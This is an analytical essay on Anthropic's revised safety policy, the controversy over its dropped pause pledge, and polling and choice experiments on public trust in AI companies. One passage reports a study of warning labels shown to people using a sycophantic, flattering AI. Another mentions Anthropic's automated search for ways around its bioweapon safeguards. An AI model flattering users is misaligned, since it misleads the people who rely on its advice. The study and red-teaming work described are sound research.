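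| Protection against theft of models by hostile states | Anthropic promises it for more capable models | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| Published assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and to report its progress on them.

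Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety policy was the collective action problem among AI developers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also describes practical difficulties. Anthropic had expected dangerous abilities to be easier to recognize. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Government action had been slower than Anthropic hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve, since a report by the research organization RAND describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

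Williams and Freund report another argument, which counts against strict promises. Under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger huge costs or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. A strict promise that depends on a company's own judgement of danger gives it a reason to judge leniently.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the pledge. But he argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for others to trust Anthropic and for AI companies and governments to cooperate. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes an earlier exchange in which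 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed for revision and, from its second version, included an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies. Mowshowitz replies that the escape clause was for following a reckless rival to the threshold, whereas the new policy would let Anthropic get there first.

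The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company that breaks its promises should be held to account. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They were unhappy with the rewrite at first but warmed to it, because they think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. They also write that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. The critics have the better case about what people had been led to expect, and Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy are stronger than its account of what it had promised.

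The new commitments rely heavily on Anthropic's own reporting. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its own goals in October, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and did its own comparison of the system with the outside participants it pays to look for such weaknesses.

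Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. Supporters can take this as evidence that the company's judgement matters more than its written promises. For sceptics, a pause that Anthropic can end whenever it likes doesn't replace a commitment.

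### Did the public notice?

No published poll seems to have asked people whether they had heard of the change to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's survey ended more than two months before the change, so it can only serve as a baseline for later rounds. Verasight and Just Capital ran surveys afterwards but didn't ask about it.

Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage of Anthropic's rewritten safety policy presented it as abandoning or walking back the company's core safety promises, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* began with the dropped pledge. But in Verasight's survey four months later, only 51% of adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. People who have never heard of Claude are unlikely to know that its maker changed a safety policy. Anyone who wanted to keep up would also have had to read four more versions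 of the policy by July.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had kept up with reports that leading AI developers wanted slower progress and more oversight. People often overstate how closely they follow the news, but a story with a short message and famous executives probably reaches far more of them than a revision to a policy document.

A reaction is also hard to find in general measures of reputation. In May 2026, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th among 100 highly visible companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). Perhaps few people noticed the broken pledge, or they noticed and didn't mind. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon at about the time of the rewrite, and any approval it earned there could have hidden a loss of trust. The rewrite did clearly damage trust among specialists who had read the policy or discussed it with employees. They are few,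 but some of them advise governments or might work for the company.

### Distrusting every company, or not knowing the difference

People who trust no AI company and people who can't tell the companies apart may give the same answer to a pollster. A company with a good safety record might win over someone who knows too little to compare the companies, if a news story or a friend pointed out a difference, but another promise won't persuade someone who has considered the main companies and rejected them all.

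In the survey that comes closest to asking which company is safest, the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters on 2–4 May 2026 which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% chose none of them or were unsure, but the survey combines these two groups. Google came first with 10%, and Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X/xAI shared the remaining 31%, an average of between 4% and 5% each.

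Voters could name a leader on more familiar subjects, with 54% trusting Google most for online search and 34% choosing Apple for phone privacy. Google's lead on responsible AI may owe more to its long-established products than to its safety policies, since voters viewed the four older technology companies positively, by an average margin of 20 points, but viewed the four best known for AI or social media negatively. Veleonis, the consultancy that released the poll with co/efficient, advises leaders on technology and public opinion, so public distrust of the industry is good for its business. Still, a company that had persuaded many voters that it was the safest should have got more than 10%.

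Verasight named a company in one question, which asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Verasight's published wording doesn't identify the model or the situation. Among people who took a side, about a third chose Anthropic on this question, and about a quarter chose AI companies on the general question about disputes. Anthropic's name might have a small advantage, but the questions differ too much to be sure. The 56% is more useful, because it suggests many people haven't formed a view of the company at all.

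Surveys about executives show clearer differences, though not consistent ones. Among co/efficient's voters, Amodei's net rating was −33, better than Altman's −51 and Mark Zuckerberg's −66. But The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% each for Altman and Zuckerberg. Young people may really be more suspicious of him, but if the survey offered only trust or distrust, some respondents who had never heard of Amodei probably chose distrust, which would have made his result worse because he is less famous than Altman.

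## Why use of AI has risen while opinion of it has fallen

More Americans are using AI despite their doubts about AI companies. Quinnipiac University asked adults several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives also rose, from 44% to 55%.

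Part of that last increase came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people with an opinion, the share of pessimists rose from 54% to 62%, a smaller but still clear increase.

### Use, expectations and trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that the share of adults who use chatbots grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed the question between the two surveys. The 2024 version asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which should have counted anyone who had tried one once, so the change is more likely to have understated the rise than exaggerated it. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults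 in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

Opinion has been less steady in Gallup's survey series with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that fewer people saw AI as harmful in 2025 than in 2023, but that this improvement had almost disappeared a year later. People surveyed have also come to feel more knowledgeable about AI, though the series does not measure how often they use it.

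| What American adults said | Pollster | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021) | 52% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 59% (2024) | 59% |
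| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% |

People's expectations of AI have worsened more than their trust in the companies behind it, which was already low. In Pew's surveys, the overall share of people who lack confidence in the companies stayed at 59%, though it fell among Republicans (from 60% to 53%) and rose among Democrats (from 59% to 65%). Over the same period, the share of adults using chatbots grew by nearly half, so most new users evidently didn't need to become more confident in the companies first.

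Opinion of AI has fallen most among young adults. In Gallup's series, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They turned against AI a year before the public as a whole did. Pew, using a different question, found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Yet this age group is also the most likely to use chatbots.

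Worry about jobs is the best candidate for why opinion of AI has fallen. The share of Gallup's youngest group who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Quinnipiac found that the share of all adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The pollsters didn't ask people why their opinion of AI had changed, so this explanation is a conjecture, but the timing fits. These figures offer no evidence that safety promises, kept or broken, had much effect on opinion.

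### Britain's daily users and everybody else

Opinion of AI has also fallen in Britain, but more slowly. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023.

YouGov's British poll of autumn 2026 is especially useful here because it asked about AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* concludes that most Britons have a negative opinion of them, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* gives the figures. Overall, 59% viewed AI companies unfavourably, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. Opinion varied enormously with use:

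| How often people use AI | Unfavourable view of AI companies |
|---|---|
| Daily | 34% |
| Weekly | 52% |
| Less often | 55% |
| Used to, but stopped | 69% |
| Never | 76% |

Daily users were the only group in which favourable views (41%) outnumbered unfavourable ones. TechRadar takes this to mean that exposure changes people's minds. A single poll can't show that, and the differences between groups give reason to doubt it. Weekly users were only 3 points less hostile than people who use AI more rarely, but daily users were 18 points less hostile than weekly users. If using AI made people approve of it, hostility should fall more evenly as use increases. Daily users seem to be an unusual group, perhaps because AI is especially helpful to them.

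Although former users have tried AI, their opinion of it is closer to that of people who have never used it than to that of current users. Some probably stopped using it because they disliked the companies or the product, while others may have come to dislike the companies only after a bad experience.

### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

There are three possible explanations for the British pattern. People who trust AI companies may be more willing to use their products, using the products may make people trust the companies, or something else, such as age, income or curiosity about technology, may increase both trust and use.

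Trust surely matters to some non-users. In Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked American non-users about five possible reasons. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%, and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45%. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%, and 67% thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next year. The list didn't include distrust of the companies, so the survey can't show how many people stay away for that reason. It does suggest that a company hoping to attract these people with a safety promise would first have to interest them in chatbots.

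Many more people in Britain and the United States now use AI, but opinion of it has fallen. These trends suggest that any trust people gain from using AI has not been enough to outweigh bad news. Use may still have improved opinion, because worry about jobs grew over the same period and opinion might have fallen further if fewer people had tried AI.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* describes a "self-reinforcing spiral" in which trust and use feed each other. Its evidence is that 26% of weekly users see AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. The gap could be the same if only one affected the other, or if neither did. Bouyzourn and Birch's *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 students in Britain, reports that frequent use "increased trust". But the researchers questioned most students only once, so they found only that use and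 trust go together. They also found that ChatGPT's reputation had no significant effect on how much students trusted it after accounting for factors such as perceived expertise and ethical risk, though with 115 students they could easily have missed a small effect.

A third factor could create the pattern only if it affected both use and opinion. In a rough check using Quinnipiac's tables, neither age nor gender met this condition. Among baby boomers, 39% had never used AI, compared with 16% of Generation Z, but almost equal shares of the two generations (58% and 55%) expected more harm than good. Men and women were about equally likely to have used AI, but 42% of men and only 26% of women expected it to do more good than harm in their lives.

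TechRadar's *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers* reports a YouGov poll in Britain in which 55% of people aged 18 to 24 would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, compared with 42% of all adults. Younger people use it more even though they are more likely to want it gone, so the link between use and approval is probably stronger among people of the same age than in the national figures.

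Income explains more of the difference in opinion between users and non-users, but it looks much too weak to explain all of it. Among Americans in households earning under $50,000, 38% had never used AI and 26% expected it to do more good than harm. In households earning over $200,000, the figures were 7% and 52%. If opinion depended on income alone, a sample with equal numbers from these two groups would have about 42% optimists among users and about 30% among non-users, a gap of 12 points. In the British poll, daily users and non-users were 42 points apart, though the countries and questions differ, and daily users are a more select group than everybody who has ever tried AI. Type of job is a similarly weak explanation. White-collar workers are far more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI at work (49% against 18%) but only 11 points more likely to expect more good than harm.

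The remaining explanation is interest in technology, which could easily lead someone both to use AI every day and to think well of the people who make it. This is hard to test because the polls don't measure interest separately from use.

### What following the same people can show

Polls from different years can show both users and non-users of AI becoming more hostile to AI companies even when nobody changes their mind, because people move from one group to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people in a group of 100 use AI. Of these, 14 (35%) dislike AI companies, as do 45 of the 60 non-users (75%). Then 20 non-users, 10 of whom dislike the companies, start using AI. Now 24 of the 60 users (40%) and 35 of the 40 non-users (88%) dislike the companies. The percentage has risen in both groups, but the same 59 people dislike the companies as before.

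Researchers avoid this trap with a panel, in which they question the same people several times. One method, called a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, starts by working out each person's usual level of trust and of use. It then looks at departures from those levels. If t is how far someone's trust is above their own average and u is how far their use is, then from one survey to the next:

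- t₂ = a·t₁ + b·u₁ + chance
- u₂ = c·u₁ + d·t₁ + chance

A positive b means that after people use AI more than usual, they trust it more than usual. A positive d means that a rise in trust comes before a rise in use. Each person is compared with themselves, so stable traits such as sex, schooling or a lifelong interest in technology can't produce a false result. Something that changes between surveys still can, since someone who starts a new job, for example, may begin to use AI and hear colleagues praise it in the same month.

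This method has worked for newspapers and broadcasters. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* applied it to four surveys of 1,294 people around the French election of 2022, and found that people used an outlet more when they trusted it, and that using an outlet in turn affected their trust. The same might well be true of AI companies, but a newspaper's main product is reliable information, and people may want other things from a chatbot.

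Panel studies of AI are newer and mostly small. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students before they used an AI coding assistant, soon afterwards, and again after extended use. More students reported that their trust had increased after the first use, and more reported a decrease after extended use. Perhaps the tool impressed them until they had to deal with its mistakes. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people rated AI as more reliable over three surveys, but their ethical acceptance of it didn't rise correspondingly. The share who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%.

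Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times and found that trust based on weighing costs and benefits came first, then led to a more considered trust and eventually to an emotional one. This suggests that trust begins with usefulness, but the study concerned kinds of trust, so it doesn't settle whether people use AI before or after they trust it.

It is difficult to keep surveying the same people over time. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, followed Americans' views of their favourite AI from late 2024 to mid-2025, starting with 1,007 people and ending with 434. People who lose interest in AI probably drop out sooner, so those who remain could seem more satisfied than the original group would have been. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, kept 524 participants for all four surveys over 18 months, but all were Chinese university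 students.

All these AI panel studies mainly measure trust in a tool. Nobody seems to have published one that tracks both people's trust in AI companies and their choice of product, which would be needed to show that a safety reputation wins customers. For now, the most likely explanation is that people start using AI because it is useful or because they are curious, and that good experiences make some of them like the companies more. Distrust probably has a limited effect, keeping some people from starting and driving a few others away.

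High trust in a brand may be largely a result of its popularity. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that an average of 29% of people across several countries trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. A company with few users could therefore rank low on trust even if it were careful.

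### Using a product without trusting its maker

Many of the people who distrust AI also use it. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports that 38% of adults were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of these, 68% used AI tools at least occasionally and 21% used them every day. In America, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that voters disliked AI companies and their leaders, but many Americans regularly used AI, even for questions about health and household budgets.

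Usefulness is the best-supported explanation. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since only 49% of adults used chatbots, about three in five users felt more productive. People can also benefit from a tool without believing everything it produces. Only 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, less than half the share who had used AI for research. People who use AI without trusting it may check its answers, or use it only where a mistake wouldn't matter much.

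Price also helps explain why use has risen while opinion has fallen. YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms?* reports that 82% of users were on a free or basic tier. People who dislike an AI company can use its free product without giving it any money, and may feel that this is enough of a protest. That last point is conjecture, because YouGov asked about advertising, not moral objections.

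Employers choose which AI products some people use, though probably not most. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 58% of British workers who use AI in their jobs use Microsoft's Copilot and 48% use ChatGPT. Among American adults generally, 44% use ChatGPT and 17% use Copilot. Copilot's lead in British workplaces probably reflects what companies buy, but YouGov didn't ask whether anyone had been told to use it. But the British government's technology department, DSIT, found that 83% of people who use generative AI do so in their personal lives and 54% do so for work. At least 29% of users therefore use it in their personal lives but not for work, so their employers didn't choose it for them.

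The lack of a trusted alternative is harder to establish. Only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought that people or organizations who represent their interests were leading AI development, while 47% thought the opposite and 46% didn't know enough to say. The question named no company, so it doesn't measure whether people trust one chatbot's maker more than another's. People also don't have to choose just one chatbot, which makes it easy to try a more trusted one. Adding up the shares using each of the seven chatbots in Gottfried and colleagues' survey gives an average of about 2.4 chatbots per user.

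Another possible explanation is that people see AI as dangerous to society but not to themselves. Beliefs about jobs fit this well: 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The gap was smaller on Pew's broader question, where 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected one on themselves. But 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, so many people evidently use it despite thinking it will be bad for them. They may think the harm comes from AI's spread, which they can't prevent by not using it themselves. In the King's College London survey, 70% of UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

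King's College London found that 42% of UK adults deliberately limit their use of AI, including some who feel positive about it. The most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy, security and compliance, followed by a preference for working the way they already do. Generation Z was more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. Download figures would not show this sort of caution, because a person who stops telling a chatbot about their health or salary still has the app.

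## Experiments on what people will give up for a safer product

Pollsters rarely ask people what they would pay for more caution from AI companies, but several research teams have tested this in experiments, mostly with hypothetical payments. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimates that American users value a promise that no human will review their conversations at about $11 a month. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best-known commitments are meant to protect everyone, not only the user, and no published experiment seems to have measured what customers would pay for them.

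### How choices become a price

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to know how much a good safety record is worth to chatbot users. She shows 3,000 people two chatbots that differ only in price and in whether the company behind them passed its last independent safety audit. The chatbot from the company that failed always costs $20 a month, while the price of the other varies at random.

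| Price of the audited chatbot (invented figures) | Share choosing it | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| $25 | 41% | 0.69 | −0.36 |
| $30 | 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The odds are the share who chose the audited chatbot divided by the share who didn't. Their natural logarithm falls by about 0.75 for every extra $5, or 0.15 per dollar. At equal prices the logarithm is 0.41, which measures the appeal of the safety record alone. Dividing 0.41 by 0.15 gives about $2.70, the extra price at which the sample would split evenly. Real studies vary several features at once and show each person several pairs, but most still divide the effect of a feature by the effect of a one-dollar price increase.

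Willingness to pay varies widely around the $2.70 in this example. A quarter of people would pay $10 more for the audited chatbot, and 40% wouldn't choose it even at the same price. The audited company would do better to keep its price at $20 and win its rival's customers than to charge $2.70 more. From every 100 customers, it would take in $1,200 a month at $20 and $1,025 at $25. A safety record can therefore be commercially valuable even if few people would pay much extra for it.

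In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, Wang, Min and colleagues describe six features that could combine into 3,200 different chatbots. They selected 25 and paired one of them with each of the other 24. Between December 2022 and February 2023, 957 patients at a hospital in Hebei, China, each saw six of these pairs and one repeat, and could reject both chatbots in a pair.

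Accuracy is a safety feature in a health chatbot. Women choosing between them were willing to pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) more a month for one that was always right than for one that was right 60% of the time. This estimate divides the coefficient for perfect accuracy (0.940) by the size of the coefficient for each yuan of monthly price (−0.095). Whether the chatbot collected their questions and answers had no significant effect on their choices.

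Cost has a larger effect than any other feature in Wang and colleagues' experiment, at 1.9 over the full price range of 0 to 20 yuan. They rank it near the bottom in importance, at 2.5%, because they compared the effect of a single yuan with the effect of the full range of every other feature. If they had used the full price range, cost would rank first on their measure, with about a third of the total.

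### What users pay to protect themselves

Zou's experiment is more recent and concerns general-purpose chatbots. In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the previous month. Each was asked six times to choose one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in three features of how the company treats conversations.

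| Promise | Average value a month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training of AI on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

A promise of no human review made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar made them about 1 point less likely. Participants gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices and the absence of human review for 29%. Regulators have focused more on AI training on people's conversations, but that bothered users much less than the idea of a person reading those conversations.

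*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,989 Americans that varied the price and features of AI for five purposes: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Purpose affected people's interest most, with the practical uses at the top and romance at the bottom. Making the product free raised interest sharply, though less so for friendship and romance. Privacy and personalization also affected demand, though less than purpose did, while the mode of interaction did not affect it.

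There is less research on who runs the AI. In the preprint *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to each rate 12 scenarios from a pool of 864. Every scenario described a research study in which participants would talk to a language model. People were more willing to take part if the researchers removed identifying details and asked for explicit consent, and less willing if the researchers kept the data for longer or shared it more widely. People were no less willing when a company managed the model than when the federal government did.

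People may still care which organization runs an AI. Americans trust the federal government with decisions about AI only slightly more than they trust AI companies (20% against 15% in Anthropic's survey), so comparing the two is a poor way to test whether people mind a company running it. With 157 participants, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect. Joining a study also differs from choosing a product. Alzughbi and colleagues' participants were more willing to take part when the data would be used to train or personalize AI, whereas Zou's participants would pay to avoid training. Perhaps people see training as a contribution to science when they join a study, but as a drawback when they subscribe to a product.

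### Seals, standards and warnings

An outside audit would probably reach customers as a seal or label. In a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, labels raised both trust in AI and willingness to use it (Scharowski, 2023, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*). The effect was stronger for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, than for low-stakes ones, such as choosing music. In interviews, labels seemed to ease people's worries about their data more than worries about how well the AI worked.

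*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that certification seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these seals least. People may have the same difficulty understanding METR's assessments of Anthropic.

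Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of three specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. If chatbots are similar, a company could gain some goodwill by calling its product "trustworthy".

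A seal may also help some companies more than others. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on automated financial advice, describes the idea of a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness below which a label increases trust and above which it adds nothing. If this holds for chatbots, a successful audit would help a little-known developer more than it would help Google.

The closest test of a company's own safety rules against outside ones is an experiment in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025). Each participant rated 40 imaginary AI companies, which varied on five traits with three levels each, for 243 possible combinations. The researchers discarded each participant's first 13 ratings as practice. On the trait for standards, companies at the lowest level followed their own internal guidelines, and those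 at the higher levels followed national or international ones.

Outside standards raised trust, consistent with polls in which people preferred government or joint rules to rules each company writes for itself. Transparency and benevolence mattered more. Benevolence here meant that a company thought about its technology's benefits for society and listened to customers. The quality of the company's data and the reliability of its technology mattered less, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, participants assumed the products worked well enough. But the standards were general industry standards, so the result doesn't show what people think of a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

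Warnings have had small effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people in four groups, all of whom saw a sycophantic (flattering) AI. One group saw no label, and the others saw labels of increasing severity. A basic notice that this was AI made no detectable difference. A label disclosing the flattery lowered people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations, and one describing the flattery's impact lowered it by 0.11. An effect of 0.15 means that the average person who saw the label was less inclined to return than about 56% of those who saw none. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The labels had even less influence on whether people followed the AI's advice.

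People may react more strongly to a harmful reply than to a warning about one. Customers can see a bad reply more easily than they can see that a company has kept a safety promise. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, a paper listed by the Wharton business school, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied "companion" apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. They found mental health crises in a small but not negligible minority of real conversations. Several commercial apps they tested often failed to recognize signs of distress or respond to them properly. In a separate experiment, people reacted negatively to risky and unhelpful replies, which the researchers regard as a risk to companies' reputations.

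A security guarantee may not be enough to persuade people who don't use chatbots to start. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 51.4% of non-users in Britain and the United States would not use one even with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security products, so it had little reason to want this result.

### Trusting a company and using its product

Prissé and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Frank and Otterbring in 2023, which found that people who trusted a company more were more willing to adopt its AI services. Frank and Otterbring asked about real companies, which is closer to the market than asking about imaginary ones. But people may trust a company they know for many reasons, such as its phones working well, and the study didn't isolate what the trust was based on.

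In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% of non-users and 78% of users. Users of the two products were about equally likely to rank their own in the top three, so Claude's larger gap is due to lower trust among non-users. Zou concludes that trust in the smaller companies has to be "earned through use" rather than inherited from reputation, but acknowledges that people may have adopted products they already trusted.

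Trust evidently does not decide which assistant most people use. Of the 592 people who ranked both products on trust, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of the whole sample, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Even people who have tried Claude and trust it more may prefer ChatGPT for its features or price, or because it already holds their past conversations. Claude's share of users for coding was 33%, compared with ChatGPT's 39%, which suggests that people will leave the most popular product when another does a particular job well.

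### Private safety and social safety

Almost all of this research concerns private safety, which protects a product's user from harms such as wrong advice, leaks of personal data or harmful replies. Social safety protects everyone from dangers such as weapons made with AI's help or an AI that escapes human control. Zou, Ash and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all varied private safety features. The research on seals concerned trustworthiness in general, and Prissé and colleagues' benevolence trait covered benefits to society, not protection from catastrophes.

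The $11.20 is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is worth to its customers. People who pay for privacy get all the benefit themselves, whereas people who pay for social safety share the benefit with everybody else. People buy fair-trade coffee, so the policy's value to customers probably isn't zero, but it could easily be much smaller than the value of privacy.

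Private and social safety can also conflict. To catch people asking for help with weapons, a company may have staff read conversations that its software flags as suspicious. Zou's participants would pay more to avoid human review than to avoid anything else in the experiment. If a company competed for customers by promising that staff would never read their conversations, it might gain a reputation for safety while its product became easier to misuse.

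Two newer experiments also seem unlikely to settle the matter. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to offer about 5,000 American adults ten choices each between AI assistants that differed in provider, performance and price, with a public-sector assistant available to half of them. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, planned a similar experiment with 2,310 students in six European countries, varying features such as price, accuracy and privacy. Neither registration mentions the developer's safety record as a feature or includes results.

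In an experiment, researchers could offer people chatbots of equal quality from two companies, one of which had delayed a model until it passed outside tests, and vary the price and the privacy terms separately. They could display the delay prominently to some participants and mention it only in small print to others. Comparing these groups would help to show how much the safety record still matters to people when they have to notice it for themselves.

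### When the money is imaginary

The usual objection to choice experiments is hypothetical bias, people's tendency to say they would pay more than they really would. Zou's survey gives some reason to worry about this, since more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

That gap doesn't prove that the concern is insincere. Some people may not pay for privacy because they don't know what they are getting without it, and roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained AI on their conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures, such as deleting their history, each person had used. People who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more measures than similar people who didn't, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more.

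Another estimate makes the $11.20 look high. *What is Generative AI Worth?* measured how much Americans would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40, and the average was $124.50 because some people valued chatbots very highly. Zou's participants therefore valued a single privacy promise almost as much as the median adult valued having chatbots at all. The comparison is rough, since Zou surveyed only users and the median adult may hardly use AI. Still, it is hard to believe that so much of a chatbot's value to its users depends on nobody reading the conversations.

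Two features of Zou's method could have contributed to this result. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice experiment can give valid economic values only if it includes brand names, prices and the option to buy nothing. They also show that people who don't know the market may infer normal prices from the experiment itself. Zou's plans had no brand names. Zou let people refuse both plans but left those refusals out of the calculation, so the values describe only people who would have taken one of the plans.

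Some researchers think hypothetical choices are a reasonable guide to real ones. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), on how to train AI from human judgements, uses imaginary payments and cites Murphy and colleagues (2005) as an example of the frequent finding that real and imaginary payments don't give very different results. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) argues that choice experiments are more reliable than other ways of asking because weighing products against each other resembles real shopping. Neither argument is very reassuring about safety, which people may claim to value because it sounds responsible. Embarrassment can also lead people to understate their interest in a product. Ash and colleagues' participants thought others were more interested in AI companions than they said they were themselves, and the researchers conclude that stigma hides some of the demand.

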